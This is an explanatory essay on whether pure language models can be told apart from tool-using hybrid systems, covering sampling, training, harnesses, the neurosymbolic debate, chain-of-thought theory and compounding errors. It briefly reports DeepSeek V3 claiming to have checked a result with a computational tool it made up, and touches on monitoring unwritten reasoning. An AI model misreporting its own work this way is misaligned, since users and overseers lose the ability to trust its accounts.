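# Pure language models and tool-using systems: can they be told apart in claims about AI capability?

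## What is an autoregressive language model, and what is added to it?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. The large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude write one piece of text at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, and adds it to the end. Such a model is called autoregressive because each new piece depends on all the pieces before it. Other designs exist, but even *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a paper about one of them, describes autoregressive modelling as the mainstream scheme.

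Most AI products combine a language model with other software, such as a code interpreter, a search engine, a proof checker, or a program that runs the model repeatedly until a job is finished. A hybrid system is a language model together with outside programs that compute, fetch, store, select or check while it works. A pure language model usually means one that only generates text, with no outside program doing any of those jobs. People dispute whether the label has a definite meaning, partly because they use "pure" in different ways. Starting with the model alone and adding the parts one at a time helps show how those uses differ.

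### Tokens, the chain rule and the sampling loop

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Common strings are single tokens, and rare ones are split into several. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, a limit called its context window.

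Language models split numbers into tokens in different ways, so two models given the same sum may be working with different symbols. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama 3 puts up to three digits in one token, while Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit. Llama groups digits from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so 4738 becomes 473 and 8.

For any sequence of tokens, the network returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole text follows from it by the chain rule:

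P(x₁ … xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

In words: multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. If a three-token text has factors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.18. The rule holds for any probability distribution over sequences, so it assumes nothing about language. What is particular to an autoregressive model is that it computes these factors directly and writes in the same order. (Whether that order limits what a model can work out is a question of its own.)

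The network needs a loop around it to generate text. The loop feeds in the prompt, receives a distribution, selects a token, appends it, and feeds the longer sequence back in, until it reaches a special end token or a maximum length. Greedy decoding always selects the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which are usually adjusted first. Temperature is a common control. A setting below 1 shifts weight towards the more likely tokens, and a setting above 1 shifts it towards the less likely ones (*States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, 2025). Another control limits which tokens can be drawn. Radford and colleagues drew only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step for their published samples.

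The trained network outputs probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary code outside it use them to select the text. So even the simplest language model has a little software around it.

### Stages of training

GPT-2 went through one stage of training, now called pretraining. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the model as "trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of web pages. At each position in the text, the training procedure compares the model's distribution with the token that came next and slightly changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make that token likelier. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the training text.

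Fine-tuning on examples uses the same training calculation but applies it to requests paired with good answers, written by people or other models. The model learns to continue a request with an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of matching existing text. A person or a program scores them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

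*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows how much the rewards can improve a model's multiplication. The training data showed the full schoolbook working for some products and only the answer for others. When only 10 or 25 percent of the sequences included the working, the model's greedy answer was almost never right after next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100 percent. In some runs, random sampling before reinforcement learning had produced right answers about as often as the working appeared in the data. This suggests that the model could already multiply when it wrote out the steps, and that the rewards made it write them out by default.

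In recent models these stages overlap. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes every step of building an open model. The team pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material such as mathematics and code, and added 50 or 100 billion tokens to get it used to long documents. They then trained it on example answers, followed by preference tuning (learning from pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement learning. But the midtraining data already contained instructions and thinking traces, which the team included to prepare the model for the later stages.

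*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that training for frontier models now includes a midtraining stage. The paper's own recipe, from NVIDIA, mixes in a small share of transcripts from tool-using agents. A "base model" from 2026 may therefore have learned from records of tool use before fine-tuning, unlike GPT-2.

### The additions

The smallest addition is a chain of thought, which is text that the model writes before its answer and that stays in the context while it writes the rest. The loop is the same and only the output is longer. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, attribute most capability gains since GPT-4 to this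 kind of written-out reasoning.

To call a tool, the model writes text in an agreed format. An outside program recognises the format and executes the request, and the result goes into the model's context, where the network processes its tokens like any others. Training code still has to track which tokens the model wrote. The recipe in *AgentV-RL* (2026) excludes user inputs and tool outputs from the loss (the quantity that training reduces), so the model is trained to produce only its own part of the transcript.

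A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a proposed answer is correct, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or a second language model. To prepare its data, *AgentV-RL* used one model to write answers to mathematics questions and another to judge them eight at a time. The number of correct answers served as a rough measure of difficulty.

Verifiers matter most when combined with outside search, which generates many candidates and selects or recombines them. If a model solves a problem in 30 percent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 percent. Researchers call this quantity pass@k, here with k = 8. A user gets a right answer 94 percent of the time only if something can pick out the right attempt, as a perfect verifier would.

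Finally, the harness, or scaffold, is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and decides when it stops. Anthropic says of its own coding product, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Anthropic also explains in *How Claude Code works* that without tools, Claude can only respond with text. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka thinks that the surrounding system matters as much as the model in many applications, and that this helps to explain why coding agents can seem far more capable than the same models in a plain chat window. Some of these combinations are also called neurosymbolic, which means that they join a neural network to explicit symbolic procedures such as computer code or logic.

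### One multiplication, three ways

Take 4,738 × 6,129, which is 29,039,202. A model can arrive at that number by three quite different routes.

The model can answer immediately. The prompt ends with an equals sign, and the model itself generates every token of the product. That takes eight tokens if the model reads single digits, or three (290, 392, 02) if it groups digits as Llama does. This is difficult because the leading digits come first, before any of the carrying that may affect them, and because the middle digits depend on many smaller products. The 9 in the thousands place, for example, depends on ten of the sixteen products between single digits of the two numbers.

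In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found that small networks never learned those middle digits from questions and answers alone. They got fewer than 1 percent of four-by-four-digit products right, and adding layers did not help. The same small design reached 100 percent when training began with written steps and gradually removed them, so that the network had to carry out the steps internally. A network of that size could therefore do the multiplication, and the obstacle was how it learned.

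Accuracy also improves with model size. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, measured 90.6 percent accuracy on four-digit products for Qwen3.5-397B, with ten solved examples in the prompt and no working allowed. Small models are often wrong, but a typical wrong answer is about the right size, with some incorrect digits. Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5 percent of three-by-three-digit products right, yet across all their problems its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1 percent.

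The second route is written long multiplication:

```
4738 × 9    =    42642
4738 × 20   =    94760
4738 × 100  =   473800
4738 × 6000 = 28428000
42642 + 94760     =   137402
137402 + 473800   =   611202
611202 + 28428000 = 29039202
```

As with the direct answer, the model produces every token by sampling from a next-token distribution, and no arithmetic unit checks the lines. But each line requires a smaller step, and later lines can draw on earlier ones, which can greatly improve accuracy. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 14.2 percent of its multiplication problems right at the minimal reasoning setting and 97.8 percent at the maximal one, where a right answer had to match the first 15 significant digits.

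The steps can still go wrong. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79, wrote both partial products correctly (558 and 4,340), and then added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After reinforcement learning, it got the addition right.

On the third route, the model writes a line of Python, `print(4738 * 6129)`, in the format of a tool call. The harness passes it to an interpreter, which returns 29039202, and appends those digits to the context. The model then writes a sentence containing the answer. The product now appears twice in the transcript, first as the interpreter's output and then as the model's copy. The interpreter did the arithmetic outside the model, while the model chose the tool, wrote the right expression and copied the result. It could have made a mistake at any of these three steps.

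A reader who sees only the final answer cannot tell which route produced it. In *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 (2025) informally tested 67 models on seven products, including 1,234 × 5,678, with five attempts at each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 attempts right, including those at multiplying two nine-digit numbers. The write-up does not give their reasoning or tool settings, so any of the three routes could have produced these scores. Bai and colleagues similarly caution that some proprietary models that can multiply may be relying on tools. A model's own account does not settle the question either. In sanand0's 2025 run, DeepSeek V3 referred to checking its result with a "reliable computational tool" that it had made up.

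### Five things that "pure" can refer to

The multiplication already pulls two ideas apart, since the written working involves no outside program but is hardly a single leap to the answer. Altogether, at least five properties hide behind the word:

1. One-token-at-a-time form. The model writes in sequence, with each token depending on those before it. Diffusion language models, which refine many positions together, lack this property.
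2. The training objective. The model has learned only by predicting existing text, without rewards for its own answers.
3. A single unselected stream. The output is what came out of one run, and nobody chose it from several.
4. No outside execution. No other program computes, fetches or checks anything while the model works.
5. No outside controller. No other program rewrites the context, schedules further calls to the model or decides when the job is done.

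GPT-2 was trained only to predict web text. It wrote one token at a time, with no tools and nothing controlling it beyond the sampling loop, but a person selected its most famous output, a news story about English-speaking unicorns. Radford and colleagues label the story a cherry pick of 10 samples in their paper, and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that a good sample takes "a few tries". Other samples in the paper were not selected this way. If a pure language model must also work without selection, then purity is a property of a particular output rather than of the model.

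One of GPT-2's scores also relied on an added filter. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model scored 52.66 percent by itself and 63.24 percent with a filter against stop-words, the very common words that rarely end such a passage. OpenAI's announcement listed the higher figure.

OpenAI's Codex, a present-day coding agent, shows nearly the opposite pattern. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works. The harness sends instructions, tool descriptions, details such as the current folder, and the user's request to a server that runs the model. The server arranges them into a prompt, turns the prompt into tokens and samples the model. If the output is a tool call, such as a command to display a file, the harness runs the command, appends the result and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces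 an ordinary message to the user.

In an ordinary Codex session, the model generates its tokens one at a time, as GPT-2 does. As Bolin describes the loop, it doesn't choose among several candidate answers, so in that respect the session is closer to a pure language model than the unicorn story is. It differs from a pure language model in its training objective, because Codex runs reasoning models, and in its use of execution outside the model.

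It is less clear whether these systems have an outside controller. The model ends the turn itself, by producing output with no further tool call, but the harness controls what is in the model's context. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction, and the model continues from that instead of the original history. Claude Code does the same and goes further in places. It inserts its own reminders into the conversation, and it can start subagents, which are separate runs with their own context that return a summary. In one mode, a classifier reviews most of the model's proposed actions and blocks the risky ones.

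If we run the same reasoning model outside its harness, with its tools switched off, and ask it once to calculate 4,738 × 6,129 and show its working, it has all five properties except the training objective.

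## Who says the difference matters, and why?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has made the best-known argument that it matters whether a result came from a language model alone or from one with tools. He bases his argument on a theory about what neural networks can learn, which he held long before chatbots existed.

### Marcus's argument

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes an experiment he first ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks read and wrote the numbers in binary, with one unit per digit. They could then copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on odd ones. Given 15, a network would answer 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit always had to stay off during training, and the network never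 learned to switch it on. Adding more units or layers did not help.

A one-line program that returns its input, x, is correct for every number because its rule applies to any value of x, whether or not that value resembles earlier cases. Marcus argued that neural networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and badly on those further away, and that many of their other faults follow from this.

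Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, applied the theory to two new models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks learn well from data but generalise poorly beyond it.
2. Symbolic systems, such as computer code, generalise well but are poor at learning.
3. So a combination of the two should do better than either alone.
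4. Recent systems did much better when they could run code, while the returns from simply training larger models were shrinking.
5. So the recent progress supports neurosymbolic AI, and counts against the idea that scaling alone is enough.

Most of the evidence for step 4 comes from a chart xAI showed when it launched Grok 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test, scores without tools flattened as training grew, and scores with tools were much higher. Marcus also ran some informal trials. A version of ChatGPT that was apparently not using its code interpreter drew a crossword grid and reported that one column read REACT, when it actually read RCRCT. With code, o3 could build proper grids quickly.

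Marcus also distinguishes pure language models from hybrid systems. He writes that GPT-2 was pure, that GPT-4 probably was not, and that o3 certainly is not when it runs code. He doubts that GPT-4 was pure because he suspects its guardrails included symbolic filters. By this strict standard, even GPT-2's better LAMBADA score was not the result of a pure language model, because it depended on a word filter.

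### Hinton and Sutton against hybrids

In 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, ended a survey in *Nature* by calling for symbolic rules to be replaced with "operations on large vectors". Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* quotes the line.

Hinton explained his objection to hybrids in a 2018 interview with Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence*. He said conventional AI researchers see symbols going in and coming out, and wrongly conclude that there must be symbols all the way through. He compared them to carmakers who admit that electric motors are good and then use one to inject petrol into an engine. The researchers, he said, wanted deep learning as "a kind of low-level servant" to supply what their reasoning programs needed.

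In o3 the roles are reversed. The network controls whether a computation is run, writes the program and interprets the result, while Python only runs the program. Marcus quotes a different remark by Hinton, that recent progress had not come "from people putting programs inside", and replies that a code interpreter is literally that. But people supplied only the interpreter, and the model writes the programs. Tool use is therefore less embarrassing for Hinton than Marcus suggests, although it is hard to reconcile with Hinton's flat statement, also in the Ford interview, that hybrid systems are not the answer.

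Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a more general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, methods that build in human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that use more computation. Available computing power looks fixed over the length of one project, so building in what people know helps. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it win by a large margin. He has since applied this argument to hybrids in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), where he calls adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element" probably a mistake.

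People often cite the bitter lesson as a reason to scale up language models, but Sutton does not. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from what people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he made the same point at MIT, describing language models as both an example of the lesson and a counterexample to it. Marcus also doubts that larger language models are enough, but for nearly the opposite reason, since he wants to add explicit structure and Sutton wants to depend less on what humans already know.

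The bitter lesson may not be an argument against using a Python interpreter. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation. The hard reading rules out a need for tools, but the soft one doesn't necessarily, because an interpreter is general-purpose software that runs whatever program the model writes and contains no strategy for the problem at hand.

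Much of this dispute is about classification, as the case of AlphaGo shows. The DeepMind program, which beat a Go grandmaster, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Sutton told Patel that "learning and search" had beaten symbolic methods, and he counts AlphaGo among the successes. Marcus counts it as a hybrid, because tree search is a symbolic technique from the 1950s. They agree on how the program works, so no further fact about AlphaGo could settle whose view it supports.

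Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an empirical observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

### Replies to Marcus

According to Marcus, LeCun first responded to the 2018 paper by calling it "mostly wrong". LeCun replied more fully in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, a Noema essay he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning. They agree that symbolic reasoning looked like the next obstacle for deep learning, but they think networks may be able to learn it without built-in symbolic machinery.

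The multiplication results partly support this reply. Small networks learned to multiply once their training began with written steps, and GPT-5 became far more accurate when it could reason at length. This is a real change since 2022, when Marcus gave arithmetic as one of four reasons for building hybrids in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus. But none of these results shows a network multiplying numbers of any length without error, as a program does. They weaken his premise about generalisation but do not refute it.

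LeCun also objects that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, Scientific American reports. The technical difficulty is real, because training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. A symbolic test such as "if x is greater than y" jumps from one outcome to another, so a small change usually has no effect and gives training no guidance. Tool calls avoid this difficulty because reinforcement learning needs only a score for the final answer, so no signal has to pass back through the interpreter.

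Marcus also accuses OpenAI of adopting neurosymbolic methods without publicly acknowledging it. This is hard to accept. In 2021 OpenAI published a paper on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and followed links by writing commands for a text-based browser. Its paper on Codex, from the same year, described a model that wrote Python programs. The researchers ran these programs against tests to evaluate the model, but did not give it the results. The Grok 4 chart, which xAI showed at a launch event, marked the scores with tools separately. However, the companies mostly did not use the word "neurosymbolic".

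A better reply is that the symbolic half of these systems is old and the change was in the network. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of the Cyc project, published a test of GPT-3 on CycL, a logical language that Lenat's team had developed to encode common sense. The model had to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. According to Scientific American, the output at first amazed the Cyc team, but on inspection it was full of errors, including one that had the date touching the object. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, concludes from this that simply combining a symbolic engine and a neural network is pointless.

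Python was available in GPT-3's day too, but interpreters became so useful to language models mainly because later models learned through training to write correct programs for them. Marcus writes that the labs are building in the capacity to call an interpreter "rather than learning it", which is only half right. Engineers connect the interpreter, but training on records of tool use, like those in NVIDIA's recipe, helps teach the model when to call it and what to write. Marcus comes close to conceding this in the same essay when he warns that the code still comes from a system that depends on similarity to its training examples, and can therefore be badly wrong on unfamiliar problems.

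The claim that language models need tools is much weaker than the claim that they are the wrong approach. A model that needs an interpreter for exact arithmetic could still be the right centre for a larger system, so the gain from tools on the Grok 4 chart is evidence only for the weaker claim. Some people do make the stronger claim, but their arguments don't depend on whether a model can run Python. LeCun warned in January 2026 that the industry's focus on language models was leading to a "dead end", according to NYU (2026), and The Tech reports that he has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory that drops them. He argues that AI needs to understand the physical world, and Sutton argues that it needs to learn from experience.

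Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, considers the debate a distraction. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better," she told a magazine.

### A prediction, an explanation and a claim to credit

When Marcus writes that events have vindicated neurosymbolic AI, he conflates a prediction that scaling would stall, an explanation of why current systems work, and a claim to have been right first. Different evidence is relevant to each, and the evidence supports some much more strongly than others.

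The prediction has varied in strength. In 2022 Marcus suggested that deep learning might already be running into the limits of scaling, citing a contest at the dungeon game NetHack in which a purely symbolic program had just beaten the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus (2024) wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI would "soon flame out", though not disappear completely. The 2025 essay makes the narrower claim that adding pretraining data and computing power would not by itself fix reasoning errors and invented facts.

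Marcus's 2024 forecast that generative AI would flame out was wrong. He has since called Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the language model, and Claude Code runs on a language model. He can answer that it also depends on its harness, but that is part of his explanation of progress and doesn't make the forecast correct.

The narrower prediction is harder to judge. A clean test would compare models that differ only in the scale of their pretraining, with no tools and the same later training. Companies rarely publish such a comparison because they change several things at once. The Grok 4 chart comes fairly close, but it covers a single exam, and Marcus notes that the units on its horizontal axis are unclear. Belle and Marcus still argue against the view that scaling is all you need in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. That view may well be false if taken literally, but few leading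 systems now depend on it.

The explanation needs a different experiment, in which the same model attempts the same problems with and without a tool. Marcus has evidence of this kind, and it does show that tools help. But it does not show how much of the progress from one generation to the next came from tools. For that, we need four scores. Here is an invented example:

| | Without tools | With tools |
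|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 12 |
| Newer model | 30 | 45 |

Turning on the tools raises the newer model's score by 15 points, from 30 to 45, but comparing those two scores doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the better model. The total improvement, from the older model alone to the newer one with tools, is 35 points. The better model accounts for 20 of them without any tools, and tools would have given the older model only 2. The other 13 appear only when the better model and the tools are combined, so it makes no sense to credit them to either one.

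Cleaner evidence that the two approaches have complementary strengths comes from Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who trained with Kaelbling. She built a system in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are arranged. Scientific American reports Mao's estimate that a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy on the task. Her system needed a tenth as many, and with a hundredth as many it still reached 92 percent. This is what we would expect from Marcus's first two premises. However, people designed the system's division of labour for one kind of question, which makes it very different from a language model with a general-purpose interpreter.

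Marcus's explanation also gets weaker as he broadens the meaning of "symbolic". In his 2025 essay, the term covers reasoning models that try several solutions and combine the results, and models trained on data generated by symbolic rules. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Marcus quotes in support, counts any language model with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic by definition. Under a definition this broad, almost every modern success is neurosymbolic, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the theory.

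As for credit, Marcus's standard answer to his critics is that he never wanted to abandon deep learning and always asked for hybrids. His writing supports this. The 2018 paper describes deep learning as "one tool among many" and has a section on the need for hybrid models. The 2022 essay, despite its title, ends with a case for combining the two traditions. More recently, somebody asked Marcus why he saw the labs' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as a failure, and he replied on X that he did not. The introduction to a podcast interview, Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, says he believes we need to "ditch LLMs", but that is the host's paraphrase and goes further than the 2025 essay.

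He was less right about the form hybrids would take. The early steps he praised in 2018 mostly put symbolic operations inside the network, for example by giving it a built-in memory it could read and write. In 2025 he described code interpreters as bolted on, called for much closer integration, and thought that leaving language models "at the core may be a mistake". Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code have a language model at the core, and most of their symbolic machinery is ordinary software outside it.

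## Does predicting one token at a time limit what a model can do?

Writing one token at a time does not, by itself, rule out any behaviour. By the chain rule, every probability distribution over texts has a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly. This includes distributions that contain only correct proofs or only well-plotted novels. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this arguably the most tempting defence of next-token prediction.

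A perfect next-token predictor may be impossible to build. To write only correct proofs, it would have to identify, at the first token, which openings can still lead to one. A real model could fall short because its network does too little computation per token, because small errors build up over a long output, or because training doesn't produce the right predictor.

### What fits into one pass

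Most large language models are transformers, which are networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the numbers stored for every position in the text, using information from earlier positions. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in parallel but does not add layers. A model with 60 layers does 60 rounds of processing before it writes the next token, whether the problem is 2 + 2 or a maze with a thousand junctions. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed this constant number of steps among the reasons language models "do not really reason".

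*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how much writing out intermediate steps changes which problems a transformer can solve. Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows, though their width can increase within limits.

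TC⁰ contains many problems, including addition, multiplication and sorting. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that it excludes many problems made of long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists a thousand swaps of two cups. The ball's final position depends on all the swaps and their order. If the standard conjectures are right, no transformer can answer this immediately for lists of every length.

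With a chain of thought, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each written token goes back in at the bottom of the network, so the next step starts from a result instead of starting over. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the gain depends on how much the model writes, compared with the length n of the input:

| Tokens of working | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
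| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed set of states, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row covers the problems that computer scientists usually call efficiently solvable. To prove that a transformer can solve them, Merrill and Sabharwal let each written token record one step of a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network reconstructs the tape's current contents from this record instead of storing the tape. Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in polynomial time, so the transformer can't solve problems outside this class.

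*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related result for circuits. A transformer can simulate a circuit using a chain of thought with roughly as many tokens as the circuit has gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, still gives the same general picture and adds that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its chain of thought has no length limit.

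These theorems are about idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume, for example, that attention (the mechanism that draws on earlier positions) can ignore irrelevant positions completely, and that numerical precision grows with the length of the text. They also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Most importantly, the proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

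Real models can do far less than the theoretical limit allows. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole-number value between −99 and 99, and asked them to add up the values of a list of words. Without writing out intermediate steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, could not reach 80 percent accuracy on lists of more than six words. Yet this problem is in TC⁰, since a circuit can look up all the words at once and add the results in parallel.

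Multiplication is also in TC⁰, yet Bai and colleagues' small networks failed to learn it when trained on answers alone. A much larger model usually got four-digit products right without writing out any steps. For tasks of this size, the theorems are little help in predicting what a model can do in one pass, so we have to measure it.

The theory does explain why researchers care whether a model's reasoning is written down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure, first proposed at Google DeepMind, of the longest chain of dependent computation that never passes through something a person could read. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers keeps this chain short. A design that fed its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words could have a far longer chain. Redwood wants AI companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning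 their designs allow, because people can't monitor that reasoning by reading the output.

### Is a language model a universal computer?

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, whereas a language model can only process as much text as fits in its context window. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, work around this limit by changing the sampling loop. In the ordinary loop, each new token depends on the most recent ones. In their version, the window starts at the beginning of a long string and moves forward one symbol at a time, while the model's output is added to the end. The window eventually reaches that output, so the string works as a queue that stores the output until the model processes it.

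This matches a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963. Each rule in a Lag system determines what to add at the back of a string based on the symbols at the front. Schuurmans and his co-authors designed one with 2,027 rules that imitates a known universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. They then wrote a single system prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that the model, with greedy decoding, applied every rule correctly.

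They describe the model as "unaided", which is reasonable compared with earlier work. A previous proof of the same kind used an outside memory and a program that did part of the computing by interpreting the model's output. The new loop performs the same simple operation after every step, regardless of what the symbols mean, and stops at a halt symbol.

Still, the loop does more than ordinary sampling. It stores a string that can be far longer than the context window, and it determines which part of that string the model receives. It also lets the model add two symbols in some steps before the window moves on. If every step used up one symbol and added only one, the memory could never grow beyond the length of the input, and the system could not simulate every Turing machine.

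So the model is universal only in combination with the loop. With an ordinary sliding window and greedy decoding, the model has only finitely many possible contexts, so if it never stopped, it would eventually return to an earlier one and repeat itself forever. A lookup table with 2,027 entries could replace Gemini in the experiment, and the system would still be universal. Under the strict definition of purity that forbids an outside controller, the loop makes this a hybrid system, though the loop contributes only storage and bookkeeping. The distinction matters little in practice, because a laptop also has finite memory and is universal only in the same idealised sense.

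### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's best-known objection concerns long outputs. One slide in his Harvard lecture reads "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With one error per thousand tokens (e = 0.001) and an answer of 10,000 tokens, the formula gives about 0.00005, or one chance in 22,000. LeCun adds on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He showed the formula again at New York University in September 2025, this time with the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

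The algebra is right, so the dispute is about whether the formula describes real models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

The argument that errors compound with each token depends largely on the assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake. If a model doing long multiplication writes a wrong partial product, then writes "wait, that should be 94,760" and continues from there, its final answer can still be right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a theory of how output degrades that allows for such recovery. In this theory, earlier errors add to the risk only once the meaning of the text is fixed in a way that prevents the model from reaching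 the target.

Suppose the text still goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token, but once it has gone wrong, each further token has a 0.01 chance of putting it right. The chance of being on track then levels off at 0.01/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 91 percent, and is the same at token 10,000 as at token one million. Miranda proposes testing a two-state model of this kind against real success rates to see whether it fits better than LeCun's formula.

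Recovery does not fully answer the argument, though. If one error in a hundred cannot be repaired, a text of 10,000 tokens has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such error. For a text of a million tokens, the chance falls back to 0.00005. LeCun's formula is therefore a reasonable description of errors that nobody catches, and the chance of avoiding them depends on how rare they are.

The assumption of a constant error rate is also unrealistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, because grammar and context largely determine the rest. Concentrating the errors does not by itself make a fully correct text more likely. If the ten errors expected in 10,000 tokens all fall on 100 key tokens, each with a 10 percent error rate, the chance of getting everything right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, which is slightly lower than with a constant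 rate. The chance improves only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text.

Errors are not independent either, and they can accumulate faster than LeCun assumed. In another version of their experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked for a running total without written working. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

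Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more mistakes they inserted, the more new ones the model made, and larger models had the same problem. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

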